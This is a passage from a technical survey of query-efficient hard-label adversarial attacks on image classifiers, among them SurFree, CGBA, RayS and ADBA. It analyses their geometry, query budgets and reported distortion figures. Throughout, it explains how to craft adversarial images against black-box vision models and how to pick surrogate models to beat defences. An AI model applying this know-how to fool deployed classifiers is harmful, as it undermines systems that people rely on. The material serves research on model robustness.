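OPT, Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT search over rays, which are straight lines outward from the original image. For a direction $\theta$, let $f(\theta)$ be the distance along the ray to the first adversarial image. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest $f$, so the useful gradient describes how $f$ changes as the ray turns.

This gradient contains much the same information as the boundary normal. On a flat boundary, the ray shortens fastest when its direction changes along the part of the normal perpendicular to the ray (own derivation). Early in an attack, the ray is almost perpendicular to the normal, so this part is nearly the whole normal.

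The methods differ in what they measure. OPT uses finite differences. The attacker turns the ray slightly towards a random vector $u$, measures the new distance, and computes

$$\frac{f(\theta + \epsilon u) - f(\theta)}{\epsilon}\, u .$$

Comparing values of $f$ shows how much the distance changes, but each measurement of $f$ requires a binary search. In Sign-OPT, the attacker uses only the sign of the change, which takes one query for each vector $u$, made at the old distance $f(\theta)$. The attacker then adds up the signed vectors, as in HopSkipJump.

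All of these test images are exactly as far from the original as the current boundary point. A Sign-OPT batch therefore also causes an estimation plateau, even though its probes are arranged differently.

The estimates are also about as noisy as HopSkipJump's. For $q$ perpendicular vectors, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* gives the mean squared cosine between the sum of signed vectors and the true gradient as

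$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right).$$

With $q = 200$ and a 224 by 224 colour image, the typical cosine is 0.029, the same as for a batch of 200 in HopSkipJump (own calculation).

ARS-OPT does not try to make the signs more informative, but adds momentum. The attacker keeps a current direction $\theta_t$ and a second vector $m_t$ that accumulates past updates. Each iteration has three steps:

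1. Combine the two vectors into a lookahead direction $\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\theta_t + \alpha_t m_t$.
2. Estimate the gradient there from $q$ signs, and use finite differences to measure the slope along the resulting vector $v$.
3. Update $\theta_t$ with the measured slope along $v$, and update $m_t$ with a scaled-up version of the same estimate.

The scaling makes the estimate correct on average. For $q = 200$ at this image size, the scaling factor is about 1,200 (own calculation), so each estimate is still extremely noisy and the step size for $m_t$ has to be small.

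The following are the numbers of queries each method uses to estimate one gradient. They were calculated for this reference, assuming 200 directions, 10 queries per binary search and no reuse of earlier searches.

| Method | Single-label queries | Binary searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, as in OPT | 0 | 201 | 2,010 |
| Sign-OPT | 200 | 1 | 210 |
| ARS-OPT | 200 | 2 | 220 |
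| PARS-OPT with one surrogate model | 199 | 5 | 249 |

The table leaves out the line search that OPT and Sign-OPT also need to choose the step length. For comparison, the first row uses finite differences along all 200 directions. An attacker using OPT could choose fewer directions, but the estimate would be noisier.

In theory, momentum speeds up convergence. The bound on the excess distance remaining after $T$ iterations falls as $1/T^2$ for an idealised version of ARS-OPT, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The ARS-OPT bound requires $f$ to be smooth and convex. However, $f$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, not its length, and a smooth function with this property is convex only if it is constant (own derivation). The theorem may still explain why momentum helps, but it does not guarantee this rate for the attack.

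### Measuring whether a prior is useful

PARS-OPT adds surrogate models to ARS-OPT. For each surrogate, the attacker finds that model's boundary along the current ray and computes the gradient there, which takes no queries to the target. The attacker lists these gradients first, followed by random vectors, then makes each direction perpendicular to those before it by removing only its overlap with them. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) introduced this arrangement in an earlier attack, Prior-OPT.

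The attacker needs only one sign for each random vector. For each surrogate direction, the attacker uses a binary search to measure how quickly the target's boundary distance changes, and weights the direction in proportion. A poor prior therefore gets a small weight and mainly wastes the queries used to measure it. PARS-OPT measures each surrogate direction again at the current direction $\theta_t$ to set the amount of momentum, which explains the additional searches in the table above.

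The measurement is worth the queries it takes if the prior is good. Prior-Sign-OPT, a variant that keeps only the sign for the surrogate directions as well, gives an informative direction the same weight as a random one, which wastes most of the informative direction's value. At 2,000 queries against Inception-v4, its mean distortion was 42.4, compared with 18.1 for Prior-OPT with the same surrogate model.

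A surrogate model lowers distortion much more when it is similar to the target model. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries, adding the related network Inception-ResNet-v2 as a surrogate lowered distortion from 46.6 for ARS-OPT to 14.0 for PARS-OPT. Against Swin Transformer, adding the convolutional network ResNet-50 lowered it only from 41.9 to 29.3. Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, a transformer with some features of convolutional networks, lowered it further to 12.7.

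The surrogate model's training also matters. In the PARS-OPT tests on defended models, the attack kept its advantage with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SQBA, by contrast, made only small gains on adversarially trained targets. This difference suggests that an attacker who expects such a defence should choose a surrogate with similar training.

In long targeted attacks, a prior can become a disadvantage. Against Inception-v4, PARS-OPT with one surrogate model reached a distortion of 49.4 at 2,000 queries, compared with 65.5 for ARS-OPT. By 20,000 queries it had fallen behind, at 13.7 compared with 12.7. This may be partly because the extra searches leave fewer queries for other updates. The surrogate gradient may also match the target model's less closely near the best adversarial image than it does early in the run.

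Combining a subspace with a surrogate model can work worse than using the surrogate model alone. At 2,000 queries in the untargeted test on Inception-v4, distortion was 14.0 with the surrogate model alone, 25.0 with the subspace alone and 19.6 with both. At 10,000 queries, the combination was slightly better than either alone, at 3.5 compared with 3.8 and 3.9. An attacker with a good surrogate model and a small query budget would therefore have done better sampling random directions from the full space.

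## Attacks that spend no queries on an estimate

A good subspace or surrogate model makes an estimation batch more useful, but the distortion still can't fall until the batch is complete. Maho and colleagues designed SurFree to avoid these batches. They build on an older objection to surrogate models, that training one on the target's answers uses a great many queries without producing a single adversarial example. They apply the same objection to anything that stands in for missing information, including a gradient estimate, and say it is unclear whether the reduction in distortion is worth the queries. Once SurFree has a starting point, every query tests a new candidate that could lower the distortion.

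### One iteration of SurFree

The attacker has a boundary point $x_b$ at distance $d$ from the original image $x_o$. Let $u$ be the unit vector from $x_o$ towards $x_b$. An iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction, remove its overlap with $u$ and with up to 100 recent directions, and scale the result to length 1. Call it $v$.
2. Submit images of the form $z(\theta) = x_o + d\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v)$, starting with the largest angle $\theta_{\max}$ and alternating signs: $\theta_{\max}$, $-\theta_{\max}$, then two thirds of it with each sign, then one third. Stop at the first adversarial image.
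3. If all six images fail, give up $v$, reduce $\theta_{\max}$ by 2% and return to step 1.
4. If one succeeds, use binary search between its angle and the next larger one to find the largest angle that is still adversarial. That image becomes the new $x_b$, and $\theta_{\max}$ rises by about 2%.

With the starting value of 30 degrees, the first six angles are 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees. The images at ±30, ±20 and ±10 degrees are 13%, 6% and 1.5% closer to the original than $x_b$, so the first one that is adversarial lowers the distortion immediately.

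A failed direction uses six queries, and a successful one uses one to six sign tests plus at most ten search steps, so no direction uses more than sixteen queries. The search stops early once the remaining range is below 1% of $d$, which takes about five steps for a range of 10 degrees. Early in a run, a direction therefore uses between 6 and 11 queries (own calculation, measuring the range along the curve of candidates). A failure leaves the distortion unchanged for six queries, while an estimation batch often leaves it unchanged for a hundred or more. Failures also come at different times for different images, so they don't produce plateaus in the distortion averaged over images.

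### Why the candidates lie on a circle

The images $z(\theta)$ form a circle whose diameter is the segment from $x_o$ to $x_b$. The candidate is $x_b$ at $\theta = 0^\circ$ and $x_o$ at $\theta = 90^\circ$.

Suppose the boundary crosses the plane of $u$ and $v$ in a straight line through $x_b$. The closest point to $x_o$ on that line is the foot of the perpendicular, where the lines to $x_o$ and $x_b$ meet at a right angle. By Thales's theorem, every such point lies on the circle. This is true whatever the slope of the boundary, which the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker only has to find the angle.

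Let $\psi_v$ be the angle between $u$ and the part of the boundary normal that lies in this plane. (The angle $\psi$ of earlier sections was measured to the whole normal.) A point at distance $s$ and angle $\theta$ is adversarial when $s\cos(\theta - \psi_v) \ge d\cos\psi_v$. On the circle $s = d\cos\theta$, and the condition becomes

$$\cos\theta\,\cos(\theta - \psi_v) \ge \cos\psi_v, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \cos(2\theta - \psi_v) \ge \cos\psi_v .$$

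If $\psi_v$ is positive, the candidate at angle $\theta$ is adversarial exactly when $\theta$ lies between 0 and $\psi_v$, so binary search can find $\psi_v$. At $\theta = \psi_v$ the distance is $d\cos\psi_v$, so the best angle multiplies the distortion by $\cos\psi_v$. If $\psi_v$ is negative, the useful half of the circle is on the other side, so the attacker tests both signs.

Maho and colleagues derive the circle differently. They fix the distance $s$ and find the angle most likely to give an adversarial image when $\psi_v$ is unknown. This angle satisfies $\cos\theta = s/d$, so the resulting point lies on the circle.

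On a flat boundary, two queries would be enough to reject a direction, because if the smallest angle fails with both signs, all the larger ones fail too. Starting with the largest angle uses four extra queries on a useless direction, but a good direction then gives a larger drop in distortion at the first success.

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists both SurFree and the 2022 Triangle Attack as geometric attacks. The Triangle Attack uses a more general relation than SurFree. The original image, the current adversarial example and the next one form a triangle, and in any triangle the longer side is opposite the larger angle. The next example is therefore closer to the original whenever the angle at the next example is larger than the angle at the current one. SurFree's candidates always satisfy this condition, because the angle at a point on the circle is 90 degrees.

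### What a direction is worth

Maho and colleagues extend the argument from one plane to the whole space. If the boundary is flat and the attacker finds the best angle in each of $D - 1$ perpendicular directions, the final image is the closest adversarial one, because each direction contributes its own component of the normal.

The squared cosine between the normal and the line to $x_b$ starts at about $1/D$ for a random starting direction, and each fully used direction adds another $1/D$ on average. A simple estimate of the distance after $k$ directions is therefore $\sqrt{D/(k+1)}$ times the shortest distance (own derivation). For a 224 by 224 colour image, this ratio is about 117 after 10 directions, 39 after 100 and 12 after 1,000. With 1,000 queries at 6 to 11 per direction, the attacker can try between 90 and 170 directions, roughly a thousandth of the full set, and finishes at 30 to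 41 times the shortest distance.

Drawing directions from a subspace that contains much of the normal improves these figures, as SurFree's block-transform experiments showed. Removing the overlap with recent directions helps much less at this size, because random directions are already nearly perpendicular to each other. It helps more on MNIST, where 100 directions span 13% of the 784 dimensions.

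### The ablation on MNIST

In 2020, Maho and colleagues tested which parts of the iteration justify the queries they use. They attacked 100 MNIST images with four variants, with or without the binary search and an optional interpolation step. They also attacked a single image 20 times to see how much the result varied between runs. They plotted the results as curves and did not give numerical values.

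With the sign search alone, each iteration used fewer queries, but the distortion was competitive only at the beginning of the run. The regular attack, which uses both searches, had the best balance between mean distortion and variation. Testing more than three angle sizes did not help, since the binary search refines the angle. Changing the 2% adjustment to $\theta_{\max}$ had little effect as long as it stayed above zero.

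Interpolation is meant for curved boundaries. After the binary search finds an angle $\theta^*$, the attacker looks for a third boundary point at $\theta^*/2$, fits a parabola to the three distances and searches for the boundary again at the parabola's lowest point. This sometimes reduced the distortion substantially, but the reduction varied greatly with the direction, and the two extra binary searches slowed the attack.

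The geometry helps explain why interpolation rarely improves the result. If the boundary bends away from the original with a radius equal to the current distance $d$, the circle still gives 89% of the reduction available in that direction. With a radius of $d/3$ it gives 64% (own derivation for small angles). The extra searches can therefore recover little on a mildly curved boundary. Maho and colleagues also conclude that the flat-boundary assumption is good enough for a rapid decrease, although MNIST is weak evidence for large photographs.

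### The coordinate-descent argument

Coordinate descent minimises a function along one axis at a time instead of following the gradient. Maho and colleagues describe SurFree as coordinate descent along random axes. They note that on a smooth, convex boundary, repeatedly cycling through all the directions leads to a local minimum.

They then cite a result from optimisation theory that the average convergence rate of random coordinate descent is essentially the same as the worst-case rate of ordinary gradient descent. They add that estimating a gradient takes more queries than one coordinate step. They call these arguments conflicting and leave the question open, although both, as stated, favour SurFree.

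The argument is weak because it relies on a worst-case comparison. On a flat boundary, gradient descent does far better than its worst case, since one update with the exact normal reaches the closest point, while coordinate descent needs $D - 1$ directions. An attacker has only a noisy estimate of the normal, so the fair comparison is between an update with that estimate and a few coordinate steps that use the same number of queries.

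In a small batch, each estimation query adds about $0.64/D$ to the squared cosine with the normal. A SurFree direction adds about $1/D$ but takes 6 to 11 queries. By this measure, estimation gains alignment four to seven times as fast per query. This report's own calculation assumes a flat boundary and that both attacks draw from the same space, and it leaves out the estimator's own searches. A coordinate step does take fewer queries than a step based on an estimate, but it also achieves much less.

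Yet SurFree outperformed the estimating attacks at small budgets in Maho and colleagues' own benchmark, so the calculation must leave something out. One likely factor is the subspace, because their HopSkipJump runs worked on raw pixels. Another is curvature, because an estimation batch describes the boundary around one point, which may be far from the best boundary point, while SurFree can move to a new one after a few queries.

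### DeltaBound's single-query test

SurFree uses six queries before it abandons a direction. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) reduces this to one. The attacker adds a small random vector to the current direction and submits an image along the new direction at distance $\delta_t g$, where $g$ is the current distance to the boundary and $\delta_t$ is slightly less than 1. If the image isn't adversarial, the attacker drops the new direction. Otherwise, the boundary along the new direction is at most $\delta_t g$ away, and the attacker uses further queries to locate it.

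Rossi puts the cost of a good measurement at four to eight queries, so a cheap rejection saves most of the effort. The measurement can also be short. The new distance is usually just below the old one, and the attacker keeps a record of earlier improvements to choose where to test first. (In the printed pseudocode, the attacker removes from the candidate any overlap with earlier best directions. After a rejection this would remove the current direction itself, so the program presumably works differently.)

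The difficulty lies in choosing how much improvement to demand. For a normally distributed random vector of scale $p$, Rossi's analysis gives the chance of passing the test as roughly

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g\,(1 - \delta_t)}{p\,\|\nabla g\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the boundary distance with respect to direction. This is always below one half, because half of all small random changes make the distance longer. Near a local minimum $\nabla g$ approaches zero, and almost nothing passes unless the attacker accepts ever smaller improvements.

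Rossi therefore sets $\delta_t = 1 - C/(\ln t + 2)$. With $C = 0.05$, the attacker seeks a 2.5% improvement in the first iteration and 0.6% in the 500th (own calculation). In the 2022 ablation on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries and low-frequency directions, $C = 0.05$ gave a mean $\ell_2$ distortion of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for $C = 0.01$ and 0.88 for $C = 0.1$.

The size of the random changes mattered more. With normally distributed changes and $C = 0.01$, a constant size gave a distortion of 0.79, while shrinking the size in proportion to $1/(t+1)$ gave 2.04. In theory the changes should shrink as the attack converges, but a run of 1,000 queries seems to end long before shrinking them becomes useful.

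### RayS and ADBA flip signs

RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu published in 2020, minimises the $\ell_\infty$ distance. It restricts the perturbation to a distance $r$ times a list of $D$ signs, so every value in the image goes up or down by exactly $r$. The search has three steps:

1. Start with all signs positive and use binary search to find the smallest $r$ that changes the label.
2. Flip the signs in one block of the list and measure the new distance. Keep the flip if the distance is shorter.
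3. After trying every block, halve the block size and repeat.

Starting with large blocks makes sense because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign. The restriction suits $\ell_\infty$ but is wasteful for $\ell_2$. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 0.05 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.05 and an $\ell_2$ distance of 19.4 (own calculation).

Measuring distances precisely takes most of the queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) puts a binary search to a precision of 0.001 at about ten queries, and points out that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. The attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate directions, and tests both at the current distance. If neither is adversarial, the attacker keeps the old direction. If both are, the attacker tries other distances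 until only one direction is adversarial. That direction has the closer boundary, so the attacker can choose it without locating either boundary exactly.

Suppose each of the two candidates has probability $a$ of reaching the boundary within the tested distance. If they are independent, exactly one succeeds with probability $2a(1-a)$, which is largest at one half when $a = 1/2$. The best distance to test is therefore the median of the likely boundary distances, where the attacker needs two rounds on average, or four queries. Under Wang and colleagues' fitted distribution, the median is about 73% of the current distance, well above the midpoint (own calculation).

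On six ImageNet classifiers, ADBA used 4.3 to 4.8 queries per comparison when it tested the midpoint and 3.4 to 3.9 when it tested the median. The median version gained less from each comparison and needed 1% to 18% more comparisons, but it still used 6% to 20% fewer queries in total. Against ResNet-50, the median version averaged 686 queries to reach an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.05, while RayS averaged 1,244.

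If only one candidate is adversarial at the current distance, the attacker adopts it without lowering the distance, even though the old direction may have had the closer boundary. Wang and colleagues found that checking this would take twice as many queries for very little gain.

### Whether DPAttack avoids an estimate

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) introduced DPAttack, which improves on ADBA in two ways. The first is a better starting direction. The attacker applies a block frequency transform to the photograph, draws random noise that is strongest at the frequencies where the photograph varies most, and keeps only the signs of the result, whereas ADBA starts with all signs positive. This needs no queries. On ResNet-50, the average $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary was 0.078 along these directions, compared with 0.363 for a start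 from Gaussian noise.

DPAttack's second change is to treat each run of equal signs as one unit, because ADBA's fixed blocks cut across the patterns in this starting direction. With transform blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, this leaves about 11,000 units instead of 150,528 values. When only one candidate succeeds, DPAttack also remembers it and compares it with later ones, whereas ADBA adopts it immediately.

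The ablation shows that the two changes depend on each other. With 500 queries against an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 50.5% of images. Combining the new start with ADBA's blocks lowered the rate to 37.0%, below the 45.0% for ADBA's blocks with an all-positive start. A structured start can therefore reduce the success rate if the search then breaks up its structure.

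DPAttack spends all its queries on candidate perturbations, but its theory describes the search as approximating the signs of the gradient. By the paper's bound, guessing signs at random would take about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ attempts (the paper prints $1.5^{13}$) for an even chance of finding a sign vector with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. A second theorem gives a lower bound on how well the final direction of a RayS search agrees with the gradient's signs, and this bound falls with every poorly chosen block.

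So DPAttack makes no separate gradient estimate, but its perturbation gradually becomes one. SurFree is similar. On a flat boundary, the line from the original image to $x_b$ is the projection of the normal onto the directions tried so far. Like attacks that estimate the gradient separately, these attacks accumulate information about the normal, but they avoid spending queries on images that cannot lower the distortion.

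### Small gains and curved boundaries

A random direction can reduce the distance less and less as the adversarial image approaches the best one. If the image is $R$ times as far from the original as the closest point on a flat boundary, an average direction in $D$-dimensional pixel space can reduce the distance by a fraction of about $(R^2 - 1)/(2D)$. On a 224 by 224 colour image, this is 3% at $R = 100$ but only 0.03% at $R = 10$ (own derivation for small angles). SurFree still uses six or more queries on each such direction. DeltaBound's 0.6% threshold would reject nearly all of them, using one query each. Restricting the search to a subspace only delays the problem.

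The reasoning behind SurFree's individual steps also assumes a flat boundary. On a flat boundary, the attacker never needs to try a direction twice, because the perturbation already includes the normal's component along it. On a curved boundary, the normal changes as $x_b$ moves, so the attacker has to return to old directions. A direction that fails at a small angle may also succeed at a larger one. If the boundary isn't convex, even cycling through the directions forever may not lead to a local minimum.

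Sign-flipping attacks also work less well when the gradient changes sign within a block, because flipping the block then helps in some places and hurts in others. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that among the strongest 2% of gradient values, runs of equal sign are only about one value long in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers, so flipping a large block always involves this trade-off.

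### Targeted attacks

Most of the evidence for these attacks comes from untargeted tests. In a targeted sign-flipping attack, even finding a starting point is hard. Any picture of the target class is adversarial, but RayS needs a direction made only of signs, and reducing the difference between two pictures to its signs discards the size of each change. Yuan and colleagues checked 5,000 such directions on ImageNet at 200 distances each, and only 10.1% of the directions reached the target class at any of them.

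GuidedRay, published in September 2026, finds a starting direction for the attack. The attacker takes a picture of the target class and alters it with noise, rotation, cropping or a change of colour. The signs of the difference between the altered picture and the image being attacked give a direction, and the attacker uses one query to test a point along it. If the model assigns that point to the target class, the attacker finds the boundary by binary search and continues with RayS. Otherwise, the attacker tries another variation. Neither the search for a starting direction nor RayS estimates a gradient.

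In targeted ImageNet tests with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.2, RayS never succeeded within 5,000 queries, while GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images with one target picture and 77.4% with thirty. Variety mattered more than the target picture alone. On CIFAR-100, giving RayS a single direction from the same picture helped only modestly.

Finding a starting direction can still take most of the budget. With one target picture, GuidedRay found a usable direction for only 42% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries, and successful searches took about 1,100 queries on average (calculated here from the reported means). Yuan and colleagues report that the one-query test accepts 47.2% of directions taken straight from a target picture. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% that reached the target at any distance, so the test's efficiency remains uncertain.

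The advantage largely disappears without a target class. In untargeted ImageNet tests, GuidedRay and RayS both succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries. SurFree and DeltaBound can avoid this difficulty by starting a targeted attack from the target picture, but their published benchmarks are untargeted. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* attributes the greater difficulty of targeted attacks to narrower adversarial regions and more sharply curved boundaries, and leaves a targeted version of DPAttack to future work.

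## What a batch of estimation queries buys

In a small batch, each estimation query improves the perturbation's alignment with the boundary normal several times as much as a query SurFree uses to try a random direction. Yet in Maho and colleagues' tests, SurFree had lower distortion at small budgets than the attacks that estimate gradients. Describing all the attacks with one model may help explain why. In this model, they differ only in the direction they add to the perturbation and in how far they turn towards it.

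The model and its figures are the reference's own calculations. They assume that the boundary is flat, that the boundary point lies exactly on it, and that pixel values have no limits.

### One plane and one angle

Let $u$ be the unit vector from the original image to the current boundary point, at distance $d$. The attacker chooses a second unit vector $v$ perpendicular to $u$, using either an estimate of the normal or a random draw. Let $a$ and $b$ be the components of the true unit normal along $u$ and $v$, with the sign of $v$ chosen so that $b$ is positive. The shortest distance to the boundary is then $da$, so the current image is $1/a$ times as far from the original as the closest adversarial image.

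If the attacker turns from $u$ towards $v$ by an angle $\theta$ and searches outward from the original image, the boundary lies at distance

$$r(\theta) = \frac{d\,a}{a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta} .$$

This is smallest at the angle $\theta^*$ for which $\tan\theta^* = b/a$, where it equals $d\,a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The new distance is shorter than $d$ only if

$$\tan\frac{\theta}{2} < \frac{b}{a} ,$$

which means that $\theta$ must be less than twice $\theta^*$.

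HopSkipJump fixes the angle in advance, regardless of how good the estimate is. It moves $d/\sqrt{t}$ in a direction almost perpendicular to $u$, so $\tan\theta \approx 1/\sqrt{t}$. The angle is about 45 degrees in the first iteration, 35 in the second and 24 in the fifth.

GeoDA searches only along the estimate, which puts $\theta$ near 90 degrees. The new distance is then $da/b$, so the update reduces the distance only if $b$ is larger than $a$. SurFree uses queries to find the best angle, $\theta^*$, but picks $v$ at random. CGBA, a 2023 attack, estimates $v$ and also searches for the best angle.

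### When a HopSkipJump step loses ground

Take a 224 by 224 colour image in the first iteration, with a batch of 100 probes and $a = 0.1$, so the image is ten times as far away as it needs to be. The estimate has $b \approx 0.021$. The best angle is 11.6 degrees, and any angle below 23 degrees would gain something. HopSkipJump's 45 degrees gives

$$\frac{r}{d} = \frac{0.1}{(0.1 + 0.0206)/\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.17 ,$$

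so the update makes the distance 17% longer. The halving rule of Chen and colleagues does not prevent this, because on a flat boundary the image after the full move is already adversarial.

With 100 probes, the first update brings the image closer to the original only if it starts more than about 20 times the shortest distance away. How much the fixed angle slows progress therefore depends on the starting point. The next table gives the image's distance from the original after five updates with HopSkipJump's batch sizes, as a multiple of the shortest distance. The last column uses the same estimates but turns by the best angle at each update.

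| Start | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | Best angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 | 18.2 | 32.5 | 16.8 |
| 30 | 14.8 | 32.5 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |

From a typical random start, at a distance of 388, the fixed angles lose only about 8%, because the equal weights they produce are nearly right when the batches are of similar size and the start is poor. From a start at 10, the distance rises to 11.7 and 11.9, then falls to 11.6, 11.1 and 10.6. After about 1,000 queries, the attacker still has no better image than the starting one. HopSkipJump therefore loses part of the benefit of a good starting image unless its first moves are shorter.

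### CGBA searches a semicircle

Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, remove the fixed angle. An iteration has three steps:

1. Submit $30\sqrt{t}$ probes around the boundary point and compute the estimated normal in the same way as in GeoDA.
2. Consider the plane that contains $u$ and the estimate, and in it the semicircle from the boundary point to the original image, on the side of the estimate. Submit points on it at 45 degrees from $u$, then 67.5, then 78.75 and so on, until one is not adversarial.
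3. Use binary search on the angle between that point and the boundary point, until the two ends are within 0.0001 of each other. The adversarial end is the new boundary point.

The semicircle is half of SurFree's circle, so for a flat boundary the search finds both $\theta^*$ and the shortest distance in the plane. No point on the semicircle is farther from the original image than the previous adversarial image was, so a useless estimate wastes queries but can't increase the distance.

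At a distance of 10, the search takes about 17 queries after the first test at 45 degrees, compared with 26 in HopSkipJump (own calculation). The search is precise enough for the probes. They change each value by about 0.0002, so a typical probe moves along the normal by at least twice the remaining gap.

Reza and colleagues also compare the semicircular search with a search along the estimated normal when the boundary is curved. They take a parabola with the adversarial region inside it and its lowest point at distance $h$ from the original image. In the case they work out, the line from the original image to the current boundary point is tangent to the parabola and at 45 degrees to its axis. The current distance is then $2\sqrt{2}\,h$, or about $2.83h$. A search along the exact normal reaches the mirror-image point, which is equally far away, and the next search returns to the first point,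 so the attack never improves. The semicircular search reaches a point at $1.12h$, which is 60% closer. (The printed equation for this case has a sign error, but the solution given is correct.) If the line is less than 45 degrees from the axis, a search along the normal misses the adversarial region entirely, while the semicircle still crosses its edge.

This analysis assumes the attacker knows the exact normal of the curve in the plane, which an ordinary batch does not provide. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), which keeps CGBA's semicircle and adds an estimate of the boundary's curvature, points out that the estimated normal need not be perpendicular to the boundary in this plane, because the batch is far smaller than the number of dimensions. The error can be large. In the flat model, at $a = 0.1$ with 100 probes, the boundary's normal within the plane lies 11.6 degrees from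 $u$, while the estimate lies about 90 degrees from $u$. The estimate is therefore closer to parallel than perpendicular to the boundary in that plane, which makes it a poor search direction, though it is still good for choosing the plane and the side.

An experiment by Reza and colleagues supports this. They estimated the normal at the first boundary point for 1,000 ImageNet images on ResNet50, using batches of different sizes, and then ran both searches on the same estimates. Larger batches reduced the distance for both searches, and the semicircle search gave a clearly smaller distance at every batch size. Reza and colleagues plotted these results without giving numbers.

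### CGBA-H for narrow regions

CGBA's search ends where the semicircle leaves the adversarial region. If that region is narrow and its edge curves sharply, that point can be far from the closest adversarial point in the plane. Reza and colleagues therefore designed a variant, CGBA-H, mainly for targeted attacks. The attacker takes the angle between $u$ and the estimate, which is close to 90 degrees, and halves it repeatedly until the point at that angle on the semicircle is adversarial. From there, the attacker runs a binary search along the straight line to the original image.

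The chosen point lies inside the adversarial region instead of on its edge, and the straight search then covers the remaining distance to the edge. On a flat boundary, this loses little. If the best angle $\theta^*$ is below 45 degrees, the halving stops between $\theta^*/2$ and $\theta^*$, and for small angles this keeps at least three quarters of the possible reduction. The loss is larger when the best angle is above 45 degrees, as happens after a poor start. Starting from a distance ratio of 388, a batch of 100 probes lowers the ratio to 61 with CGBA-H's search and to 48 with CGBA's.

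Reza and colleagues traced the boundary in the search plane for five untargeted and five targeted examples to see how curved it is, using 400 probes for each estimate. The untargeted boundaries were only slightly curved, while the targeted ones bent strongly around a narrow adversarial region. Ten traces are a small sample, but they show the part of the boundary that the attack uses.

### The tangent attack

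Two years earlier, *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) had changed HopSkipJump's move in a different way. Both attacks move from the boundary point to a point on a hemisphere of radius $R$ around it, on the adversarial side. HopSkipJump moves to the top of the hemisphere, while the tangent attack moves to the point $k$ where a line from the original image just touches the hemisphere, in the plane that contains $u$ and the estimated normal.

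By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the boundary is flat and the normal is exact, no point on the hemisphere leads to a closer boundary point than the tangent point does. In the model, the tangent line makes the largest angle with $u$ that the radius allows, given by $\sin\theta = R/d$. Increasing $\theta$ helps up to $\theta^*$. Beyond $\theta^*$, the tangent point falls on the wrong side of the boundary and the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

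The attacker starts with $R = d/\sqrt{t}$ and halves $R$ until $k$ is adversarial, then searches back to the boundary. The attack uses the same batches as HopSkipJump. Ma and colleagues derive a formula for $k$, so computing $k$ takes no queries.

A tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so $k$ lies on SurFree's circle (own derivation). On a flat boundary, a point on that circle is adversarial only if its angle is at most $\theta^*$. The label test that HopSkipJump already performs thereby becomes a test of whether the step is too large, and no accepted step can lengthen the distance. In the failing example, the attacker would test 90, 30 and 14.5 degrees without success and accept 7.2 degrees, which shortens the distance by 1.8%. (The first of these tests is wasted, since with $R = d$ the tangent point is the original image itself.)

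When the first radius is acceptable, the two attacks behave almost alike, because $\sin\theta = 1/\sqrt{t}$ and $\tan\theta = 1/\sqrt{t}$ give nearly the same angle after a few iterations. This may be why the tangent attack improved only modestly on HopSkipJump. In Ma and colleagues' untargeted tests on Inception-v3, its mean distortion was 52.5 at 1,000 queries, compared with 57.3 for HopSkipJump, and 7.79 at 10,000 queries, compared with 7.97.

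For curved boundaries, Ma and colleagues replace the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid that is taller than it is wide, with its height measured perpendicular to the boundary. Its tangent point is higher above the flat approximation, so a boundary that bends upwards is less likely to cover it. They made the ellipsoid 1.1 times as tall as it is wide for ImageNet and 1.5 times for CIFAR-10.

Ma and colleagues found that the hemisphere worked better in targeted attacks and the ellipsoid in untargeted ones. They suggested that the local boundary is smoother in targeted attacks because the target class occupies a narrow, scattered region. Reza and colleagues conclude the opposite about targeted boundaries. The traces from Reza and colleagues are more direct evidence, because Ma and colleagues infer smoothness from differences in distortion that are often around 1%.

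### TtBA and the two-thirds rule

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) mixes the current direction with the estimated normal, giving the normal a weight $k$. As $k$ increases from zero, the distance to the boundary first falls and then rises. The attacker uses binary search to find $k_{\text{bridge}}$, the weight at which this distance returns to its starting value, and then uses two thirds of that weight. Wang and colleagues observed that this was close to the best choice, and they added a method for detecting and escaping local optima.

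As in Sign-OPT, the attacker can compare each new direction with the old one using one query at the current distance (own observation). The attacker still has to measure the distance in the final direction, whereas CGBA's search finds the angle and the distance together.

On a flat boundary, $k_{\text{bridge}}$ corresponds to the angle $2\theta^*$, so for small angles the best weight is half of $k_{\text{bridge}}$. Using two thirds instead turns slightly too far but still gives eight ninths of the possible reduction (own derivation for small angles). Wang and colleagues may have arrived at two thirds rather than a half because of curvature, or because of the images and networks on which they tuned the rule.

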